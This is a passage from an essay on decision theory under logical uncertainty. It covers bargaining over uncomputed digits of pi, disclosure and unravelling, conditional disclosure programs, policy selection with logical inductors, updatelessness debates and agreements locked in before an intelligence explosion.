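| only the seller, or only the staple maximiser | the buyer has no profitable offer | the staple maximiser signs only if the digit is odd |
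| both sides | they trade at a price between v and 1.5v | whichever agent is due to get control refuses |

Dai's agents need shared ignorance, while the coupon's buyer and seller can trade as long as they know equally much or equally little.

#### Proving the answer

Some calculations are easy to check once somebody has done them. The person who factored 39,888,977 can convince anyone by multiplying the two primes. Cryptographers can also attach short proofs to some long calculations, as they do with verifiable delay functions.

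If every seller can prove the value of v, economists expect *unravelling*. Sellers with the best coupons prove their value to get a better price. Buyers then assume that the remaining coupons are worse, so the next-best sellers gain by proving theirs, and so on down to the worst coupon. In the end, people behave as if all the sellers had disclosed what they know. DiGiovanni and Clifton trace this result to work by Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman in 1981.

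A bank that has mixed its loans honestly has a harder time proving it, because computer scientists believe there is no simple way to prove that a network contains no unusually dense part. Arora and colleagues describe other derivatives that resist tampering in their simple model. But they also find that in some cases a buyer can't prove that the bank rigged its products even after the loans have defaulted, whereas a bettor who loses on a digit of pi can check the digit later.

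#### Knowing whether the other side has computed it

A used-car buyer can assume that the seller has driven the car, but it is harder to tell whether the owner of a fast computer has run a particular program. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that unravelling can fail when people are unsure whether somebody can disclose anything. For example, suppose half of the coupon sellers have run the program, and competition pushes each coupon's price up to what buyers think it is worth. Sellers who find that v is above about 41 prove it. Those with lower values stay silent, and buyers can't distinguish them from sellers who haven't run the program.

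The same doubt can also make a deal worthwhile. If a seller hasn't run the program, he will accept $50 for a coupon worth $75 on average to the buyer, so she gains $25 on average. If he has run it, he accepts only half the time, and she loses $12.50 on average when he accepts. Offering $50 is therefore worthwhile unless she is more than 80 per cent sure he has run the program.

The paperclip maximiser can be much more trusting. It should sign if there is more than a 1 in 10 billion chance that the staple maximiser will sign without having computed the digit, because in that case the swap would bring it, on average, ten billion times as many paperclips as keeping control. But an even-money bet creates no value, so even a slight suspicion that the other side has computed the answer is enough reason to turn it down.

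#### Agreeing on the probabilities

Like most economic models of private information, DiGiovanni and Clifton's assumes that chance determines what each party learns, according to probabilities that everyone accepts. But chance doesn't determine the parity of the millionth digit. The parties can agree to treat odd and even as equally likely, as they might for a bet, but a bargain between agents who reason about each other requires more than that agreement.

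One participant in the discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* suggested that the paperclip maximiser, to judge whether the swap is fair, has to consider how the staple maximiser would assess it in the impossible world where the staple maximiser gets control. The discussion also raised the possibility of an updateless agent with a "logical prior", a set of starting probabilities for mathematical statements that would reflect how much the agent's creator happened to care about each impossible case. Agents with different creators would have no obvious reason to share a prior. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* similarly argues that parties to any bargain may not start from the same probabilities.

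These differences hardly affect Dai's original deal, where the gains are enormous, but they matter more when the gains are modest. If each universe could hold only one and a half times as much of what the other agent wants, an agent would sign only if it saw at least a 40 per cent chance of ending up without control. An agent that put the chance at 35 per cent would refuse, even if its partner put it at 50 per cent. If they disagreed because of private information, they could try to trace the disagreement to something one of them had seen, but if they disagreed about a digit of pi, they may have started from different assumptions about a calculation that neither has done.

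### When to keep quiet

Someone who can prove what she knows may still do better by never proving anything. An example from the debate over counterfactual mugging is Scott Garrabrant's card game, which LessWrong lists as the Counterfactual Mugging Poker Game. Alice may show Bob her card, and she loses p², where p is the probability Bob states that the card is High. Bob loses p² if the card is Low and (1 − p)² if it is High, so he minimizes his average loss by stating his true probability.

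If Alice shows a fraction r of her Low cards and none of her High ones, a hidden card is High with probability 1/(2 − r). Her average loss is then 1/(2(2 − r)) dollars, so showing half of her Low cards raises it from 25 cents to 33.

If Alice decides only after seeing a Low card, she will want to show it. Bob can predict this, and unravelling then doubles her average loss to 50 cents. A commenter on *Is EDT correct* raises this as a problem for evidential decision theory, which seems to recommend showing the Low card. *Counterintuitive Counterfactual Strategies* (2014) explains that in games with hidden information, unlike chess, the best move can depend on what the player would have done in situations that never arose. Organisations that refuse to confirm or deny anything, even when the truth would do them no harm, follow Alice's policy for the same reason.

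Keeping her card hidden protects Alice only if Bob can't work it out himself. Suppose the dealer uses a pseudorandom generator with a 32-bit seed, and Bob can search all the seeds after seeing a few cards. He will then know every later card whether Alice shows it or not, and she will again lose 50 cents on average. If the dealer used a well-shuffled deck instead, no computer could work out her card.

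The strong country in the war example has the opposite problem, because it wants to prove its strength but can't do so safely. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's version, the strong country, country 2, has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors sent to assess its army would discover which. Country 1 would launch a sneak attack if it knew the location, but wouldn't risk one on a guess. And once convinced that country 2 was strong, country 1 would offer it only 50, which is no better for country 2 than war. Country 2 would therefore gain nothing by admitting the inspectors and would expose itself to attack, so it keeps them out and the war goes ahead.

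DiGiovanni and Clifton, who study cooperation between AI systems, propose *conditional disclosure* as a remedy. Each side submits a program that can respond to the other side's program. Country 2's program admits inspectors only if country 1's program commits to an agreed division and to no sneak attack. Otherwise it reveals nothing and carries out a punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can support any achievable outcome that gives each party, given what it knows, at least as much as it could secure while being punished. These can include efficient trades that Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem rules out, because the programs disclose facts that the other side can verify, while the theorem's buyer and seller can lie about their values. Conditional disclosure requires the agents to make binding commitments and be highly transparent to each other, which DiGiovanni and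 Clifton say current systems cannot do.

Programs of this kind could make the coupon trade possible by disclosing v and agreeing on a price between v and 1.5v. They couldn't make the swap of universes possible once the staple maximiser knew the digit was even, because it would keep 10¹⁰ staples by refusing and have none if it handed over control. For the swap to happen, both agents would have to commit to their programs before either computed the digit, and, as with a bet on pi, neither could prove that it hadn't already computed it.

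## How much to compute before committing

Someone offered a straight bet on the parity of the millionth digit of pi should compute the digit first if they can. But in counterfactual mugging and Wei Dai's exchange of universes, an agent may do better by committing to a policy before it calculates anything. A bounded reasoner who might face any of these games has to decide which calculations to put off, and that decision also takes some calculation.

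The table compares two simple rules for an agent that starts with a credence of 1/2. In the straight bet, the agent stakes $10 at even money on the parity of its choice. In the exchange, both agents follow the same rule.

| Rule | Straight bet | Counterfactual mugging | Exchange of universes |
|---|---|---|---|
| always compute the digit, then do what looks best | +$10 | $0 | 5 × 10⁹ paperclips |
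| always commit to an action before computing | $0 | +$4,950 | 5 × 10¹⁹ paperclips |

A mixed policy gets the best result in every column, which neither rule does alone. Under this policy, the agent computes the digit before a straight bet, but pays Omega and hands over control whatever the digit is. To choose it, the agent has to understand all three games before it learns the digit.

This makes it harder to answer Dai's question about how much an agent should pretend not to know. If it should ignore the millionth digit of pi, perhaps it should also ignore the first digit, or the fact that 1 + 1 = 2. But an agent that ignored basic arithmetic couldn't work out that paying Omega is worth $4,950. The agent has to know enough to calculate the value of the bet without knowing its outcome.

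### Two obstacles for a logical inductor

A logical inductor posts daily prices for tickets on mathematical claims, so its early prices record the probabilities it assigned before it could compute a given digit. Scott Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* explains why it is still hard to build a good decision-maker from a logical inductor.

One obstacle is that an agent never sees the results of actions it doesn't take. Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10 and uses a betting market's prices to estimate what each choice would bring. A trader who starts with most of the market's money bets that taking the $10 would bring less than $5, and the bet is void if the agent takes the $5. The agent trusts the prices and takes the $5, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet the next day.

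Having the agent pick an option at random on a small share of days lets it discover what the $10 is worth, but this remedy can fail when the agent's payoff also depends on what the market expects. Suppose the agent receives a $100 bonus whenever the market expected it to take the $5. The market can't foresee the random choices, so its expectation on those days is the same whichever option the agent takes. The $10 therefore always looks $5 better, and the random trials don't show the agent that predictably taking the $5 would earn the bonus. The agent learns to take the $10, the market learns to expect this, and the agent ends up with $10 a day instead of $105.

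The other obstacle is a version of counterfactual mugging. The agent knows a secret bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a much more powerful predictor doesn't. The agent gets the $100 bonus if the bit is 1 and the predictor expects that the agent would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0. The best policy is to take the $5 at 0 and the $10 at 1, which earns an average of $57.50. But when the bit is 0, the agent can't get the bonus, and when the bit is 1, it can't affect what it would have done at 0. It therefore takes the $10 every time.

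An ordinary Bayesian agent could solve this problem by returning to its prior, the credences it had before learning the bit, and choosing a policy for both cases. Garrabrant points out that a logical inductor's beliefs are not a prior updated on evidence, so it has no prior of the usual kind to return to.

### Choosing a policy early

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) uses the inductor's own early prices as a substitute for the prior. For the n-th decision, the agent goes through three steps:

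1. It runs the inductor for a short time, f(n) days, where f(n) is much smaller than n.
2. It uses the prices on that day to estimate how well each policy on a list would do, and picks the best. A policy here is a program that reads the market's later prices and outputs an action.
3. It runs the inductor up to day n and lets the chosen policy use the new prices.

For example, on day 10 the agent might choose its policy for the thousandth decision. If the market can't compute the digit by day 10 but can by day 1,000, the agent can choose the mixed policy. In a straight bet, it takes whichever side has the higher price on day 1,000. If Omega asks for money, the agent pays, because paying still had positive expected value on day 10.

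The method works only if the digit is too hard for the market on day f(n). A slower-growing f covers easier digits, but the agent then takes longer to reach sensible policies. Demski considers this a real trade-off, because an agent that pays for easier coins has to take stranger possibilities seriously. He calls the whole method a "dirty trick" and gives no principled way to choose f.

One of his examples shows how an agent can know too much from the start. Someone creates an agent to plant flowers and runs it only after checking that it will plant them. Planting is bad for the agent, but less bad than never existing. If the agent chooses its policy before it knows whether it exists, it chooses to plant. If its starting information includes axioms about itself or readings from its sensors, it can infer before choosing that it exists, and then it has no reason to plant.

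Choosing too early is also dangerous. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, describe the starting beliefs of such an agent as "terrible", because a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything. With the usual stakes in counterfactual mugging, the agent would choose to refuse if its day-10 market priced "odd" below about 1 cent. It would also refuse if the market's prices wrongly implied that Omega rewards people who refuse. The agent could avoid the second mistake with a policy of paying only if the day-1,000 prices still show that Omega rewards payers. But it would have to choose that policy using the day-10 prices, which might be too poor to lead it to that choice.

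Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the very beginning and decide what to do as soon as it detects one. Demski replied that the inductor's first beliefs wouldn't be good enough to recognise a mugging or deal with it sensibly.

Tuning f may not help with every problem. In *Troll Bridge*, an agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll blows the bridge up exactly when the agent is making a random trial. Demski sketches a proof that the agent will end up refusing to cross, even if it first believes that crossing is safe outside those trials. As long as f keeps growing, the early market will eventually find this proof too, so a slower f only postpones the failure. Paul Christiano doubted that the proof works, and Demski agreed that it needed more checking.

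### An agent that out-computes its predictor

An agent can also lose because it can compute more than its predictor. In *Newcomb's problem*, a player can take a closed box alone, or both it and an open box that holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted she would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted she would take both.

In a version called *Agent Simulates Predictor*, the agent has enough time to run the predictor's whole program. The predictor has less time but uses stronger mathematical axioms, which let it prove general facts about the agent without running it. The agent looks for a proof that some choice brings $1,001,000, then for a proof that some choice brings $1,000,000, and so on down. The result follows in four steps:

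1. The agent runs the predictor's program and learns whether the closed box is full.
2. If the box is full, the agent can prove that taking both brings $1,001,000, the most it could get, so it takes both.
3. If the box is empty, the best result it can prove is $1,000 from taking both, so it again takes both.
4. The predictor can't run the agent's long search, but its stronger axioms give it a short proof of the first three steps. It concludes that the agent will take both boxes and leaves the closed one empty.

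An agent with more time but weaker axioms than the predictor can simulate it, and gets $1,000. If the agent instead has less time but stronger axioms, it can't simulate the predictor but can prove that the prediction will be correct. It then takes only the closed box and gets $1 million, which is $999,000 more than it gets when it can find out what is in the box.

Policy selection handles this case well if the agent chooses its policy early enough for the predictor to follow the choice. The agent can't yet tell what is in the box, but it can see that a policy of taking one box will lead the predictor to fill it. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95 per cent sure that the agent will take it alone, the agent can take both boxes slightly less than 5 per cent of the time, which adds almost $50 to its average winnings.

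This is a stronger argument for committing early than counterfactual mugging, because the agent that fixes its policy receives the $1 million itself, which makes the problem all-upside in Demski's sense.

### What Omega leaves unchanged

Policy selection assumes that the agent doesn't yet know the digit when it chooses its policy. *Doubts about Updatelessness* describes a case where it does. The agent is an advanced inductor that has seen many early digits of pi and can predict a distant binary digit with high confidence. Omega pays the agent $2 if that digit is 1, but only if the agent would pay $1 if it were 0.

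If the digit is 1, the agent is almost sure that it will never have to pay, so it adopts a policy of paying and collects $2. If the digit is 0, it adopts a policy of refusing and loses nothing. It does better than an agent that always pays, because it agrees to pay only when it is almost sure that Omega won't ask.

Omega could object that if the digit had been 0, the agent would have calculated a 0 and refused. To predict this, he has to alter the agent's calculation, as in Nesov's version of the mugging. But an inductor's traders compute pi in many ways, including encrypted programs, random sampling and methods that check themselves for errors. Omega would have to falsify all of these, then all the mathematics connected with them, and eventually most of mathematics.

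If Omega alters only the most obvious calculations, two agents with the same beliefs can get different results. Suppose the digit of pi is 1 and both agents have a policy of paying only if Omega's request surprises them. One relies on obscure methods that Omega misses, so its altered copy still expects a 1, is surprised by the request, and pays. The other uses a familiar method that Omega changes, so its altered copy expects a 0 and refuses. Omega gives the first agent $2 and the second nothing, even though they chose the same policy, because they calculated pi differently. *Doubts about Updatelessness* concludes that the problem is unfair and that controlling Omega's calculation matters more than caring about impossible worlds. That seems right for agents whose decisions depend this much on how they calculate, but it doesn't settle the case of a simple program that just pays when asked.

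The same post suggests a more useful rule for when to learn something first. Suppose Omega uses a second bit in the $2 game, and the agent may look at an earlier bit that matches it 75 per cent of the time. Always paying is worth ½ × $2 − ½ × $1, or 50 cents. If the agent looks first and agrees to pay only when the earlier bit is 1, the game is worth ½ × (¾ × $2 − ¼ × $1), or 62.5 cents. Looking first works if the earlier bit stays the same when Omega imagines the second bit coming out differently. If Omega imagines the earlier bit changing too, the agent should choose its policy before looking.

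Demski and colleagues reach the same rule with a biased coin. Every degree of bias is equally likely, and Omega shows the player some practice tosses before the one that counts. If that toss lands heads, he asks her for $10. If it lands tails, he pays her $100 if she would have paid after heads. After ten practice tosses that all land heads, the chance of another head is 11/12, so paying loses an average of 83 cents (1/12 × $100 − 11/12 × $10). She should refuse if Omega considers only what she would do after seeing those ten heads. But if he averages over everything she might have seen in practice, always paying gains an average of $45, and she should ignore the practice tosses.

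For a logical coin, this means an agent can use any calculation whose result Omega also holds fixed when he imagines the digit being different. It is hard to say what counts as a separate result. A practice toss is a clear observation, but an hour of thought may change thousands of an inductor's prices at once, so Demski and colleagues treat the whole list of prices as the observation. A sentence describing that list is longer than any sentence with a price in the market, so they need extra rules for assigning it a probability. They present these rules as preliminary and only conjecture that the rules are enough.

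### Whether anything escapes the trade-off

Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) argues that an agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything and deciding afterwards which facts to use, because the same problem arises in that later decision. If the procedure for choosing which facts to use depends on all the facts, the digit has already affected the agent's decision. If the procedure ignores them, the agent is relying on its early beliefs, which may be bad.

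Soto made the same argument about policy selection. Richard Ngo had suggested adding another stage, in which a still earlier market decides how the early market should choose the policy. Soto agreed that extra stages could give more protection against harmful knowledge, but said the earliest stage would then make sillier decisions. He thinks no method can work for every possible set of starting beliefs, though some may work well for the beliefs people actually have.

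He sees the trade-off as common in bargaining and illustrates it with the game of Chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. A driver who waits to see what the other does can always avoid a crash. But if her opponent knows she will do this, he can go straight and leave her to swerve. Each driver therefore has a reason to commit to going straight before learning anything about the other, and if both do, they crash. Thinking about the other driver is also a way of learning what he will do, so a driver may decide to stop thinking very early.

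In the discussion of Soto's post, one participant answered that a well-designed agent would offer to coordinate and would sometimes go straight against a bully, often enough to make bullying unprofitable. Soto replied that the other driver might have a different idea of fairness and punish the agent's. Another participant preferred a fixed line between observation and calculation. When choosing a policy, an agent would ignore what it observes but always use what it calculates. This agent pays Omega when he uses a tossed coin but not when he uses pi, much as Nesov came to recommend. It never has a reason to avoid thinking, which is a considerable advantage, but it gives up the $4,950 and the exchange of universes. Soto doubted that the line is sharp, or that every rival would respect it.

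A different approach lets an agent correct its early beliefs without using the answer. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider bounded agents, which may have failed to think of some possibilities. When such an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it revises its prior to include it and reconsiders its commitments using the revised prior. They describe this as using the prior the agent should have had, and apply it to Alice, who discovers that her predictor may be "Crazy".

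The rule is clear in a case like No-mega's, who rewards people for refusing Omega. Suppose a player commits to paying Omega and then hears of No-mega for the first time. She decides that she should have given him a prior probability of 40 per cent. Refusing is the better policy above about 33 per cent, so she drops her commitment. She still ignores the fact that the coin landed tails.

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), on updateless decision theory (UDT), opens with a counterfactual mugging in which Omega repeatedly asks for payment on a single coin toss. If every request has the original stakes, a player who relies on her old credences has as much reason to make the thousandth payment as the first, even though a thousand payments total $100,000. An open-minded player might realise she had overlooked the possibility that Omega repeats the request only after tails. A policy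 of paying a thousand times would then cost $100,000 after tails and bring only $10,000 after heads, so she would have a reason to stop.

Open-mindedness is a promising remedy for terrible early beliefs, but it is harder to apply to a logical coin. Hearing of No-mega adds a possibility and computing the digit removes one, but many calculations do both. For example, an agent looking for a shortcut to the digit may discover a theorem it had never considered, and it then has to decide how much of that discovery to include in its revised prior.

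### Agreements made before the answer is known

The same timing problem arises when people negotiate contracts about an uncertain future. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals are worth making before a possible "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid progress in AI, because they depend on both parties being uncertain.

For example, Ava's mathematical research is useful only if an unproven conjecture is true, and Ben's only if it is false. They agree that whoever the answer favors will pay the other, with a trusted friend as judge. This agreement is very close to a bet on a logical coin, and they can insure each other this way until somebody proves or disproves the conjecture.

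In the main example, the United States and China expect one of them to end up with 10,000 units of resources and the other with 1. Each cares about the order of magnitude of its share, so an even chance of 10,000 or 1 is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 100. If they agree to share equally, each gets 5,000. The table shows what remains of the 10,000 units after each country gets what its gamble is worth.

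| Chance that the United States wins | Units left over as joint gain |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 |
| 90% | 6,016 |
| 95% | 3,688 |
| 99% | 879 |

Both sides would accept an equal split as long as the chance is between about 8 and 92 per cent. Outside that range, they can still agree on an unequal split. At 99 per cent, the United States would demand at least 91 per cent of the resources. On average, the joint gain shrinks as they learn more. The side that is ahead may have a reason to hold out for better terms, but the other side can offer it a larger share to sign now, which leaves both better off than waiting.

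Someone computing a digit of pi gets less warning that the gain from a deal is about to disappear. Halfway through, she usually knows no more about the digit's parity than when she began, so her credence that it is even stays at 1/2 and then jumps to 0 or 1 when the calculation ends. The gain disappears at that point rather than shrinking gradually.

Forethought's model assumes that both sides agree on the odds and receive the same news, so it doesn't cover cases where one party has secretly worked out the answer. But the essay warns that the wealthy and well-connected may understand the value of future resources before others do. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people, who were living through hyperinflation and knew little about shares, quickly sold theirs for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely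 rich.

To limit such harm, Forethought suggests testing whether people understand a deal, capping how much they can commit (at 10 per cent of their future claim, for example), and having a court or an AI arbitrator cancel deals that someone seriously misjudged given what was knowable at the time. Losing would not be sufficient grounds for cancelling a deal. This standard is hard to apply to a logical coin, because anyone who did the calculation before signing would have known the digit. The court or arbitrator would therefore have to decide how much computing each party ought to have done.
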